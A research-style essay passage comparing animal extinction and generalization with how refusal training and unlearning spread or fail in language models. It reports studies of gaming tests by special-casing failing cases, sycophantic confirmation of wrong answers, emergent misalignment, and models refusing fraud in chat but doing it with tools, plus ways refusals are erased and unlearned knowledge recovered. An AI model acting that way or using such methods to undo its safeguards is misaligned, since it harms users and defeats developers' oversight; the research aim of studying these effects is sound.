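### Traits or similar inputs

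A shared trait and the similarity of inputs can both contribute to the spread. The formula for a single training step gives the effect on input x′ of training on x as the product of their gradients. Suppose each gradient has two parts, a(x)u + v(x). The direction u belongs to a trait that affects many kinds of answer, a(x) measures how strongly the answer to x expresses that trait, and v(x) is a part specific to the topic, at right angles to u. A step of size η toward the training answer then changes the tendency at x′ by

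η [ a(x) a(x′) + v(x) · v(x′) ]

The topic part shrinks as the inputs become less alike, but the trait part does not. If a is 0.5 for both inputs and the topic part falls as e^(−d), the effects, as shares of the effect on the trained input, are as follows.

| Distance in topic | Topic alone | Topic and trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 37% | 49% |
| 3 | 5% | 24% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 20% |

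When a trait is involved, the generalization gradient levels off above zero. The equation may also explain why refusals and reasoned answers spread so differently. A stock refusal may express little about character, in which case a(x) is small and most of the effect stays near the training topic. Advice that weighs the interests of everyone involved probably expresses much more about character.

This is only a sketch, but it fits a finding cited in *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026). A model can learn a narrow fault without the broad misconduct only if training includes a penalty that keeps it close to its original behavior. The broadly misaligned solution is more stable and efficient than the narrow one, as we would expect if changing a trait the model already has is easier than learning an exception for one topic.

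The evidence for traits has weaknesses. OpenAI took a model misaligned by insecure code and restored its good behavior with only 120 examples of secure code, which looks like the reversal of a single trait. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. In its experiments, apparently rapid recoveries like OpenAI's mostly disappeared after it controlled for response length.

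A general trait such as unwillingness to help with harm also can't explain why a model refuses a request in chat but carries it out with tools, because the trait should apply in both settings. Traits themselves seem to depend on context. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI was not called Claude.

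## Whether the behavior is erased or only held back

A model that refuses a fraudulent request in chat but carries it out with tools still has the ability to commit fraud. Erasing the refusal direction made models comply again, which shows that refusal training leaves that ability in place. Developers who use unlearning usually want the information removed, because anything left in the model could appear in later outputs. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in animals that stop giving a learned response.

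### Extinction, forgetting and inhibition

Extinction is the decline of a learned response when its outcome no longer follows. A pigeon that pecks a disk for hours without earning food will eventually stop. Forgetting is a decline that comes with time alone, as when a pigeon spends a year away from the disk. In research on unlearning, "forgetting" refers to an effect of further training, which is closer to extinction.

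In conditioned inhibition, a stimulus comes to signal that an expected outcome will not occur. For example, if food follows a tone except when a light is on, the light may also suppress responses to other signals for food. *Safety Learning in Anxiety, Pavlovian Conditioned Inhibition and COVID Concerns* (2022) describes two standard tests. The summation test checks whether the animal responds less to a different signal for food, such as a buzzer, when the light accompanies it. The retardation test pairs the light with food and checks whether the animal learns this association more slowly than it would with a new stimulus. Both tests are necessary because, according to *Inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor after its compound preexposure* (2025), a familiar stimulus also slows learning but has not been shown to pass the summation test.

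When an extinguished stimulus is paired with the outcome again, animals tend to relearn the response faster than they first learned it. This suggests that some of the original learning remained.

Extinguished responses can also return without any new training. In renewal, they come back when the context changes. An animal might learn a response in one room, undergo extinction in a second and respond again in the first. *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment* (2025) notes that experimenters have found renewal in people, rodents and pigeons. Renewal can also happen in a new place. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann, 2019) counts internal states, such as having had caffeine, as contexts. It also describes spontaneous recovery, in which the response returns after time has passed, and reinstatement, in which an unexpected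 encounter with the outcome, such as a shock, brings the response back.

Renewal in a new place means the original learning spread there more readily than the extinction did. If a model refuses in chat but complies when it has tools, its original compliance may likewise have spread to tool use more readily than its refusal training did.

*Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) compares an extinguished signal to a word with two meanings, which context tells apart. It extends this account to counterconditioning, in which an old signal comes to predict a different outcome. Counterconditioning is probably a closer parallel to refusal training than extinction is, because the developer teaches the model a new response to an old kind of request.

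### How much survives

The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic theory of conditioning, treats extinction as erasure in its simplest form. Each trial changes the strength V of the association between a signal and an outcome by

ΔV = α(λ − V)

where α is the learning rate and λ is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. With α = 0.3, ten trials with food raise V from 0 to 0.97, and ten trials without food lower it to 0.03. The animal should then behave almost as if it had never learned anything, in any room and at any later time. *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017) reports wide agreement that this prediction is wrong.

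The calculation can account for renewal if the animal treats the room as a second signal, and the strength of each signal changes according to the difference between λ and their combined strength. Suppose extinction begins in a new room, with the tone at 1 and the room at 0. Both lose strength at the same rate until they add up to zero, with the tone at 0.5 and the room at −0.5. The animal no longer responds to the tone in that room, but in a neutral room the tone still has half its original strength. Extinction has therefore erased half of what the animal learned about the tone, while the room's negative strength holds back the other half.

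*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (2022) similarly explains spontaneous recovery by assuming that the room's inhibition decays over time. If so, waiting should restore less of the response when the test is in a different room. This prediction had apparently not been tested.

The inference from recovery to survival has four premises:

1. After suppression, the response is absent or much weaker.
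2. A later change in place, time or something else brings it back.
3. That change would not produce the response in a subject that had never learned it.
4. A learned response this specific depends on information inside the subject.

Together they imply that at least some of the original information survived.

The third premise needs the most care. Renewal usually satisfies it, because moving a pigeon to another room can't teach it which color used to bring food. Relearning satisfies it only if the experimenter shows that a previously trained animal learns faster than an untrained one, since the new training would teach both.

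Although recovery shows that a response was not erased, a lack of recovery does not prove erasure, because a different change of context might still bring the response back. Some psychologists nevertheless use recovery tests to look for erasure. *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans* (2016) argues that renewal should restore an extinguished memory but not one that was damaged while the brain was storing it again after recall. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* (2013) says that most research supports new learning over erasure, though some data suggest that erasure may also occur.

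### Extinguishing one member of a category

If extinction leaves some of the old learning in place, how well it works may depend on which stimulus the experimenter extinguishes. Vervoort, Vervliet and colleagues (2014), in *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction*, tested this with artificial categories whose members had no resemblance or shared history. Students learned to match one abstract figure with each of three others, and did the same with a second set of four. They then correctly matched the three others in each set with one another, without being taught those pairs. Of 51 students, 35 learned the categories well enough to continue.

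The experimenters gave an uncomfortable electric shock after one figure from the first category in 8 out of 10 presentations. They never gave a shock after the figure they chose from the second category. The students came to expect a shock after the other members of the first category too, though less strongly than after the figure that had been paired with shocks.

Seventeen students then saw the shock-paired figure 15 times without a shock. Their expectation of a shock fell for that figure and for the related figures. The other 18 instead saw one of the related figures 15 times. They stopped expecting a shock after that related figure, but their expectation after the shock-paired figure did not fall significantly.

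The two groups clearly differed in how much their expectations changed for the shocked figure, but not significantly for its relatives. The evidence that extinguishing the shocked figure protects the whole category better is therefore weaker. Skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, was too irregular to confirm the full pattern.

An ordinary generalization gradient can explain this one-sided result. Suppose the shocked figure has a fear of 1, and a share g of anything learned about one figure spreads to each of the others, so each relative has a fear of g. Extinguishing a figure adds just enough inhibition to cancel its own fear. Extinguishing the shocked figure takes an inhibition of 1, of which g spreads to each relative and cancels its fear. Extinguishing a relative takes an inhibition of only g, of which g² spreads to the shocked figure, leaving it with a fear of 1 − g². The table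 shows the result when g is 0.5.

| Figure | Fear before extinction | After extinguishing the shocked figure | After extinguishing relative 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocked figure | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Relative 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Vervoort and colleagues acknowledge a version of this explanation. The students expected fewer shocks after the related examples, so they had less to unlearn. The original example may therefore be special only because it produces the strongest response.

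An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *A Comparison of "Direct" Versus "Derived" Extinction of Avoidance Responding*, Roche, Kanter and colleagues (2008) taught people that one nonsense syllable came before disturbing photographs, which they could avoid by pressing a key. People also pressed the key when they saw a second syllable that they had learned to treat as the same as the first. Nine people then saw the first syllable repeatedly without photographs, and nine others saw the second.

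| Syllable extinguished | Later avoidance of the trained syllable | Later avoidance of the related syllable |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 76% of trials | 67% |
| Related | 54% | 24% |

Extinguishing the trained syllable ended avoidance of it in only one of nine people, while extinguishing the related syllable did so in five. Vervoort and colleagues point out that the direct procedure had failed, so there was no extinction to spread. They add that people may keep avoiding something after their fear has declined, and that whether someone presses a key is a cruder measure than a rating.

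This explains the first row but not the second, which the calculation above may help explain. Before extinction, people in that group avoided the related syllable on 73% of trials and the trained one on 78%, so they had almost as much to unlearn about the related syllable as about the trained one, and more of the effect could then spread back. With nine people in each group, however, chance could also have produced much of the difference.

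### The return of a response pattern

Renewal can restore some of the pattern of a behavior as well as its frequency. In *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* (2026), Benavides, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave six rats a row of five levers, and only the middle one produced condensed milk. The rats pressed the middle lever most and some of the others occasionally. This is a gradient over what the animal does, unlike Guttman and Kalish's gradient over the colors an animal saw.

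The rats then spent six sessions without milk in a chamber with a different smell, lighting and walls. They pressed much less, and their presses were more evenly spread across the levers. When they returned to the first chamber, still without milk, five of the six pressed the middle lever more often than at the end of extinction. The rates were only 5% to 25% of those during training.

To compare the patterns, Benavides and colleagues ranked the levers by each rat's share of presses. For every rat, the ranking in the first session back correlated more strongly with the ranking at the end of training (0.80 to 0.98) than with the ranking at the end of extinction (0.29 to 0.89). But a ranking of five levers is a coarse measure, and a separate measure of how evenly the rats spread their presses did not change significantly on their return.

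In a second experiment, six other rats could get milk from any of the five levers and developed their own preferences. These preferences also returned in part, but less consistently. If language models behave similarly, a change of context might bring back the one answer that the developer tested, along with related answers in roughly their old order of likelihood.

### A prediction for language models

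Suppressing a related example should protect a model less than suppressing the original example. Xiang and colleagues' cross-language results fit this, since unlearning always worked best in the language used for the original teaching.

Developers are usually in the position of the experimenters who extinguished the response to a related stimulus instead of the original one. A model learns about a real person from many documents, while the forget set typically contains questions that someone wrote afterward. An experiment with invented facts could control the wording used in both learning and unlearning. The experimenter would teach the model a fact in one wording, train the model to forget it in another, and test the first. A second run would use the original wording for unlearning instead.

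If the model answers both wordings equally well before unlearning, the calculation for the figures predicts equal protection in both directions, with 1 − g of the tendency left in the other wording. If the original wording still had an advantage, that would mean the first example has a special status.

Carpenter and colleagues report that varying the contexts and stimuli during extinction reduces renewal, both in the laboratory and in the treatment of phobias. The equivalent for a model would be a forget set that covers several wordings, languages and tasks. Even if this suppressed the behavior more broadly, it would not by itself show that the information was gone.

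### Evidence that unlearned knowledge persists

Xiang and colleagues recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma, without retraining the models or giving them the removed answers. This satisfies the third premise fairly well. They tuned the procedure on the forgotten questions to measure the worst-case leakage, but they adjusted too few settings to hold the answers to 40 questions. A random version of the procedure recovered much less.

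The models' hidden states also suggest suppression. Unlearning mostly left the early and middle layers' hidden states unchanged and mainly altered those in the later layers, which turn the model's internal representation into words in a particular language. Xiang and colleagues point out that similar hidden states do not prove a model is still retrieving the same fact, so the recovery is stronger evidence. Both models had learned the facts late in training, and the unlearning covered only two authors. Results might differ for facts learned in pretraining or for larger forget sets.

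For privacy, the possibility of recovery matters more than the model's usual answers. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, distinguish behavioral forgetting, in which a model appears to forget on a particular test, from information inaccessibility, in which nobody can recover the information by a specified range of means. They propose three levels of testing, each more demanding than the last:

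- the original forget set
- other routes to the same information, such as paraphrases, translations and different scripts
- deliberate attempts to extract it

Most current benchmarks test only the first level. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed TOFU's statistical test of forgetting in English, Spanish and Italian but failed it in Hindi script. That failure does not prove that the facts were recoverable, because something else could make the model differ from one that never learned them. Lizzo and Heck accept that even testing at all three levels could not certify deletion.

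The paper's analysis of the model's parameters gives some reason to think that unlearning can go deeper. Removing a component shared by several languages caused forgetting in all of them, while removing a component specific to one language mainly affected that language. Targeting the shared component might therefore block access to the unlearned material in several languages at once.

### Claims of lasting removal

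Singh and colleagues describe the forgetting their method produces as almost irreversible. To test whether the knowledge would return, they gave unlearned models two kinds of further training, one an easier test than the other. They again counted a fact as known if any wording brought it out. By that measure, the original model knew 76% of the facts. The table shows the results for their longer unlearning runs.

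| Method | Known after unlearning | Known after the easier test | Known after the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Singh and colleagues' method | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Gradient difference and the new method looked equally successful before the further training, but only the new method's effect lasted. The length of the unlearning also mattered. When Singh and colleagues stopped their own method halfway, the model got none of the facts right at first but 23% after the harder test.

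Singh and colleagues also retrained the model on two of the five forgotten topics and tested it on the other three. It got 5% of those facts right at first and 15% after five times as much retraining. This is good evidence of durable suppression and may be evidence of erasure. But they tested models of at most 8 billion parameters on single questions, and they acknowledge that other languages or stronger probing might reveal failures. They did not test Xiang and colleagues' recovery procedure.

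Testing whether facts were erased or only suppressed requires a comparison model that never learned them. The experimenter would try to recover the facts in the same way from that model and from the model that has undergone unlearning. If more of the facts can be recovered from the second model, some of the information survived.

Relearning offers a graded measure. Let n₀ be the number of training examples that the untaught model needs to reach a given accuracy, and n₁ the number that the unlearned model needs. The saving is

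S = 1 − n₁/n₀

If the untaught model needs 100 examples and the unlearned one needs 40, the saving is 60%. Complete erasure should give a saving near zero. A clearly negative saving would also count against erasure, because it would mean the unlearned model is slower to learn the facts than the untaught one, as an animal is in the retardation test.

A positive saving could have other causes, such as familiarity with the style of the questions. A stricter version would retrain both models on a random half of the facts and test them on the other half. If the first half gives no clues to the second, the untaught model could only guess, so any advantage for the unlearned model would have to come from what it learned originally.

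The experimenter also needs a model that still has the facts but has learned to withhold them. If the recovery attempt fails on that model, it is too weak to detect suppression, and its failure on the unlearned model is little evidence of erasure. If it succeeds on that model but leaves the unlearned model no better than the untaught one, erasure is more likely, at least for that kind of recovery.

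It is hard to build a comparison model that was never taught the facts a large model learned in pretraining. With a small model, an experimenter could pretrain one copy on text that includes invented facts and a second copy on the same text without them. This would also avoid relying on facts added late in training.

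## Whether the psychological method fits language models

The case for using generalization gradients to study suppression rests on four premises:

1. An experimenter can order inputs by their distance from the training example without looking at the model's responses.
2. The experimenter can measure how strongly the model responds to each input.
3. The strength of the response changes regularly with distance.
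4. A curve fitted to some inputs predicts the responses to others.

If all four are true, a developer can test a few rewordings and translations of a refused request, then use the gradient to estimate how the model will treat untested requests. Without the fourth, the gradient still summarizes the test results, but the developer can't use it to predict how the model will treat other requests.

### Ordering inputs without looking at the responses

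Wu, Meder and Schulz (2025), in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, review a well-known criticism of similarity, that any two things are alike in endless ways. The request for a fraudulent email is similar in topic to the request for a warning, in aim to the mailbox job, and in length to a party invitation. Fixing the similarity scale in advance answers the circularity objection, but the chosen scale may still be unrelated to how the effects of training spread.

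Some evidence suggests that a scale fixed in advance can help predict how far a behavior spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained two small models to show four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins or cheating on coding tests. They trained a separate copy of each model for each behavior under each of 15 system prompts, 120 copies in all. Before training, they measured how far the hidden states under each system prompt were from those under the model's default prompt. The greater this distance, the more the behavior stayed confined to the prompt used in training. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

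A correlation of 0.72 accounts for about half of the variation. Zhao and colleagues say that their distance can rank training contexts by how narrowly a behavior will spread but can't give a calibrated estimate of how far. Their distance also differs slightly from the distance in a gradient, which runs from the training input to the test input. So the first premise seems reasonable for rankings but has less support for distances with a fixed unit. One-way transfer between languages is also a problem for any scale that gives the same distance in both directions.

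### Measuring the response

Counting refusals is easy but can miss changes in the model. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), three models' refusal rates on harmful prompts stayed near a noise floor of 2% to 3% throughout further training, so a gradient of refusal rates would have been flat, even though the models' next-word probabilities kept changing. The probability of a refusal is a more sensitive measure. It also suits this purpose better than a general measure of change, which rises even when the model changes in ways unrelated to refusing.

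A more serious objection is that two models can have the same refusal rate for different reasons. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) make this argument about AI agents in general in *Position*. In one example, two agents try to fix a bug and both pass all the tests, but one has written special code for the failing test cases while the other has repaired the underlying fault. They conclude that researchers should study agents the way psychologists and biologists study people and animals, by changing the circumstances systematically and observing what the agents do.

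They also define what a behavioral test should achieve. Let M be the usual score and φ the property of interest, such as the agent's strategy. The score fails to identify the property if there are two agents A and B for which

M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B)

A behavioral test is an additional measurement that differs between the agents whenever φ does.

Suppose two models each refuse 95% of the fraudulent requests in their training data, but one responds to words such as "password" and the other to signs of fraud. Testing both on a harmless warning about passwords and a Turkish translation of a fraudulent request would show the difference. Being able to tell such models apart is probably the best reason to borrow the psychological method, and it doesn't require the response to follow any particular curve.

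The definition is hard to satisfy, however, because two models that respond identically to every test input may still differ on an untested one. Cherep and colleagues regard research on models' internal workings as complementary, since researchers can find a pattern with a behavioral test and then use internal analysis to investigate what produces it.

### Similarity, rules and plateaus

Some associations spread smoothly in language models. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), researchers gave four models made-up text that linked one end of a range of descriptions to higher life satisfaction. In three of the models, predicted life satisfaction changed smoothly across the range, including for descriptions in the middle that the text had not covered. Reversing the link reversed the gradient, and unrelated text in the same style produced no gradient. The fourth model,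 Claude, had a flatter gradient with no statistically significant differences from the control.

The results for suppression are less regular. Damage from unlearning usually shrank with distance from the unlearned material, but training on Anthropic's advice chats reduced misconduct more than training on examples that closely resembled the tests.

The main theoretical objection to the third premise is that a model may learn a rule, which either covers an input or doesn't. A model that perfectly followed the rule "refuse anything that helps with fraud" would refuse the rewording, the translation and the mailbox job equally often, and would answer the request for a warning. Its refusal rate would be the same for all inputs the rule covers, regardless of their distance from the training examples, and would drop sharply for inputs the rule doesn't cover.

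According to Wu and colleagues, psychologists argued for decades over whether people generalize by rules or by similarity. Rules can be combined and allow rapid transfer to new cases, but they are rigid and hard to learn. Similarity is easy to compute and more flexible. The review concludes that theories combining the two have largely settled the dispute. In one of these, Bayesian concept learning, the learner considers many possible rules at once and gives each a probability. After n examples, the probability of a rule h is proportional to

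p(h) / |h|ⁿ

if the rule covers all the examples, and zero otherwise. Here p(h) is the rule's probability beforehand and |h| is its size, meaning how many things it covers. Narrow rules gain an advantage with every example, because a broad rule would probably have produced more varied ones. The chance of carrying the response over to a new input is the total probability of the rules that cover it.

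A small made-up example shows how this produces both gradients and plateaus. It has four equally common kinds of request, each further from the first: fraudulent emails to bank customers, other fraudulent emails, other fraud, and other crimes. The learner considers four rules, which cover the first kind only, the first two, the first three, or all four, and initially treats them as equally likely.

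| Training requests | Bank emails | Other fraudulent emails | Other fraud | Other crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bank email | 100% | 52% | 28% | 12% |
| Three bank emails | 100% | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| Ten requests, covering all three kinds of fraud | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |

The learner uses only rules, but its gradient is smooth after one example because it doesn't know which rule is right. More examples of the same kind make the gradient steeper, as extra practice did for Hearst and Koresko's pigeons. Varied examples turn the gradient into a plateau with an edge. A smooth gradient is therefore compatible with rule-based learning, just as plateaus in two-response training are compatible with generalization by similarity.

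Comparisons between people and machines don't settle which process language models use. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) report that people tend to start with a simple rule and shift toward comparing new cases with remembered examples as they gain experience. Neural networks lean toward similarity but also use rules. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) used a game in which players infer a concept from example numbers. People switched flexibly between rules and similarity, while the language models relied more on mathematical rules and needed more examples.

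With sentences, the difference between people and models was reversed. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people generalized from the grammatical form of sentences, while the models appeared to do so only when they could also reach the answer through similar meanings. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that people's ordinary use of language also depends on similarity and frequency, so this difference doesn't make the models unlike people in general.

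If models rely on similarity, an experimenter must choose which training example to measure distance from. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that success on a test problem was more closely related to the problem's similarity to the most relevant training item than to the number of similar training items. By analogy, the distance to the nearest refused request may predict refusals better than the number of refused requests nearby.

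To test whether refusals follow a rule or depend on similarity, an experimenter could choose pairs of requests that people judge equally fraudulent, with one much closer than the other to a training example. The model should refuse both equally often if it follows a rule about fraud, and the closer one more often if it depends on similarity. The third premise could hold under either result if "regularly" allows for a plateau, but a plateau makes distance much less useful. The experimenter would mainly need to know where the plateau ends, and a curve fitted within it can't show that.

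### One refusal direction or several

Using a single gradient for refusal also means assuming that all refusals are the same kind of response. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction supports this assumption, but Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found differences between kinds of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, they computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too vague to answer, tasks the model can't perform, and harmless requests that sound harmful. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

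Adding any of these directions still had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether it appealed to the law or expressed confusion. At the strength used in the main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests whichever direction the researchers added. Rates this close to 100% could make differences between the directions hard to detect, but Joad and colleagues report that refusals of both kinds also rose together at weaker strengths.

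Erasing the directions gave clearer evidence that refusal has several parts. In 27 of the 33 combinations of model and category, erasing one category's direction stopped fewer than a quarter of the refusals in a mixed test set. Erasing a direction computed from all the categories together stopped 70% to 87%, depending on the model. Joad and colleagues then broke the internal activity of two of the models into smaller features. Many kinds of refusal shared a core set of features, while other features were specific to a style or subject.

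Other studies distinguish refusing a request from recognizing it as harmful. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes findings from 2025 that many different directions can each control refusal and that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Over-refusal may also differ from the refusal of harmful requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), erasing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but harmless requests that the model wrongly refused had hidden states among those of requests it answered.

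Refusals on different topics share a common core, so it is reasonable to use refusal as a single measure of response. But a single gradient across all topics could average together several different curves, so an experimenter should plot fraud, violence and unanswerable questions separately. Harmless requests also need their own curve, because over-refusal may not simply be a weaker form of the response to harm. The refusal direction would be a poor scale for measuring distance between requests, because it tracks the response that the distance is supposed to predict.

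### Predicting responses to new inputs

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide some of the best evidence that the spread of a trained behavior can be predicted. They trained five models to give unsafe advice in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the models then gave unsafe advice in others, such as home repairs. They did the same with excessive flattery. For each pair of fields, the rates in the trained field and the new one were related by roughly the same line across models and training settings:

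z(p_new) ≈ α + β · z(p_trained)

Here z is the function used to calculate discriminability (d′), and α and β are constants fitted for that pair of fields.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested the line on models they had left out when fitting it. Their measure was the share of the variation that the predictions explain,

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions, zero for predictions no better than the average, and negative for worse ones. The median was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. There were exceptions. When the training was on extreme sports and the test on medicine, one model had a slope β of 0.16, while the other four had slopes from 0.39 to 0.66.

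The strength of training also matters when comparing two gradients, because the slope, β, affects how much the rate in the new field rises with the rate in the trained field. Suppose α is −0.5 and further training raises the rate in the trained field from 50% to 95%. The rate in the new field then rises from 31% to 87% if β is 1, but only to 69% if β is 0.6. Changing common training settings mostly moved models along the same line, but restricting training to different layers changed the slope. When models were trained on medicine and tested on home repair, β was 0.63 if only the first three layers could change and 0.37 if only the last three could. There was no such difference for flattery.

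These experiments taught models a behavior instead of suppressing one. Their predictions also concerned how a new model would behave on a known pair of fields, whereas the fourth premise is about new inputs to a known model. Su and colleagues' unlearning experiments are closer to what the premise requires. For topics left out of the fit, their predictions from embedding distance were useful but far from precise.

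A curve that fits one dataset well may predict another poorly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) fitted curves relating the strength of an intervention on Gemma 2 to the model's preference for a target concept, then applied them to new data. R² was at least 0.85 for all five types of intervention on one dataset, but negative for three of them on another, with a low of −4.25. These curves used intervention strength rather than input distance as the horizontal axis, so curves based on input distance could predict better or worse.

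### What experimenters can and can't control

Language models are in some ways much easier to study than pigeons. Guttman and Kalish had only one chance to train each bird, but an experimenter can copy a model, train each copy differently, and compare them all with the original. The experimenter can also test the models without changing them.

Language models have a huge and mostly unknown training history. If a model refuses a Turkish request after being trained to refuse an English one, the refusal may have spread from English, or the model may have learned it in Turkish during earlier training. Thalmann and Schulz note that as training datasets have grown, it has become harder to distinguish generalization from prior experience. They recommend defining the ability clearly, testing it in several domains, and using tasks that are new to the people or models being tested. Psychologists often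 invent objects for this purpose, and TOFU uses invented authors.

Even invented material doesn't remove the influence of earlier training. Zhao and colleagues trained copies of a model, each under one of three system prompts, to praise users who proposed correct solutions. The copies then confirmed wrong solutions an average of 20.7 percentage points more often under their training prompt than under other prompts. This gap shrank to 7.4 points when the researchers had first trained the model, without a system prompt, to mention goblins. The earlier training on an unrelated behavior had made the later behavior spread more to other prompts.

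Chance differences in pretraining can also matter. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) used ten versions of a small language model that differed only in their pretraining random seed, which sets things like the starting parameters. All ten then learned the same facts about invented people, cities and countries. On questions that required combining two facts, their scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. Someone who tested only one version could easily mistake its score for a general result.

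The inputs are also harder to control. Changing the wavelength of a light leaves its shape and position alone, but translating a request changes its words and often its script and length. It also changes how much similar text the model was trained on. An experimenter can partly address this by changing one attribute at a time and then testing combinations, but some attributes will still change together.

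### The Generalization Spectrum

The closest existing design to a full test of the method is in *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 programming problems and tested it at five levels, each sharing fewer attributes with the training problem than the one before. The first level is the original problem solved in Python, and the second is the same problem solved in C++. The third puts the same task in a new story. The fourth is a different problem that needs the same type of algorithm, and the fifth is an unrelated problem.

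Zhang and colleagues checked this order with text embeddings. Average similarity to the original problem statement was 1 at the second level, where the statement is unchanged, and fell to 0.51, 0.37 and 0.35 at the next three levels. The last two levels are almost equally far from the original in wording and differ mainly in the type of algorithm, so the scale measures shared attributes better than it measures text similarity.

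The design also compares training methods at equal mastery of the original problems. Otherwise, one method's effect could appear to spread further just because that method had taught the model more. The table shows the results at about 70% mastery (69% for supervised training and 71% for reinforcement learning).

| Test problem | Solved before training | Gain after supervised training | Gain after reinforcement learning |
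|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in Python | 26% | +43 points | +46 points |
| Same problem, in C++ | 24% | +20 | +38 |
| Same task, new story | 29% | 0 | +14 |
| Different problem, same type of algorithm | 24% | −6 | +8 |
| Unrelated problem | 22% | −2 | +12 |

The gains from supervised training disappeared within two steps, while those from reinforcement learning shrank but remained. Part of the difference at the first step was a side effect of copying Python solutions. After supervised training, 17.6% of the C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. When Zhang and colleagues instead used supervised training on the model's own correct solutions, only 6.8% failed to compile, and more of the gain remained at the distant levels. So the source of the training answers can matter as well as the training method.

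The decline with distance and the advantage of reinforcement learning at the nearer levels also appeared with another model and with 256 training problems. The advantage at the two most distant levels did not reappear, as the methods gave about the same results there. The rise from 8 to 12 points at the last step could be due to chance, because each level had only 64 problems.

The experiment measured a skill, for which wider spread is nearly always better. Suppression is supposed to stop at harmless inputs, and the experiment had no equivalent of those. It also can't show whether reinforcement learning would make refusals spread further. With generic contrast examples, Xue and colleagues found less over-refusal after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, so the two methods could well rank differently for suppression.

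### A complete experiment for suppression

A full test for refusals could combine the Spectrum's levels and equal mastery with harmless requests and predictions made in advance. Starting from a saved copy of the model, the experimenter would suppress help with email fraud and help with an invented topic, such as the products of a fictitious company, which the model had no reason to refuse before. Comparing the two would help show how much of the spread depends on the model's earlier refusal training.

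Separate copies of the model would then learn to refuse through either supervised training or reinforcement learning, with matched contrast examples in both cases. Training would stop when a copy refused about 80% of the trained requests. At 99%, a ceiling effect could hide the gradient, and the two methods wouldn't be comparable if their copies stopped at different refusal rates.

The test requests would vary in wording, language, setting and whether tools are available. With two versions of each attribute, there are 16 combinations, including the original. Each combination needs a request the model should refuse and a closely matched one it should answer, such as the fraudulent email and the warning. The experimenter can use the refusal rates on both to calculate discriminability (d′) and the criterion at each step. The experimenter would also send each request several times, because an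 average refusal rate can hide all-or-nothing responses to individual requests.

Before seeing any responses from the trained copies, the experimenter would record each test request's distance from the nearest training example on several scales, such as the number of changed attributes, text-embedding distance, and distance between hidden states in the saved copy. The saved copy would also answer all the test requests, so that the experimenter could separate new refusals from old ones.

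The whole procedure has to be repeated. The ten versions of the small language model had a range of 24 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 8 points between versions. If other models vary as much, the average of ten runs would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, compared with 8 for a single run. Training ten versions of a large model from scratch would cost too much. Repeating only the refusal training is much cheaper, but it can't reveal differences that come from pretraining.

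Finally, the experimenter would fit a curve to some of the requests and predict the rest. A simple choice is

z(refusal rate) = a − b · d

where d is the distance, a is the strength of refusal at distance zero, and b is how quickly it declines. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the trained requests and 60% of those at distance 1. Then a is 0.84 and b is 0.59, and the curve predicts refusal rates of 37% at distance 2 and 18% at distance 3. The harmless requests would get their own curve.

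The strictest test would leave an entire kind of change out of the data used to fit the curve, then predict refusals for it. For example, the experimenter could fit the curve to rewordings and translations in chat, then predict refusals when the model has tools. The experimenter should compare these predictions with those of two simpler methods. One predicts the average refusal rate for every request. The other bases its predictions on people's judgments of whether a request helps with fraud, without using distance.

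An unlearning version of the method would use invented facts and measure correct answers instead of refusals. Every step would need neighboring facts for the model to keep. The method would also need a copy of the model that had never learned the forgotten facts, to show how many answers a model could guess.

### Results that would count against the method

The method would fail most clearly if its curve predicted behavior on new requests no better than the average rate does. If this happened repeatedly on every scale chosen in advance, gradients would describe past tests but wouldn't help a developer anticipate how the model would respond to new inputs. Failure on a single scale would be weaker evidence, because another scale might capture the differences that affect the model's behavior.

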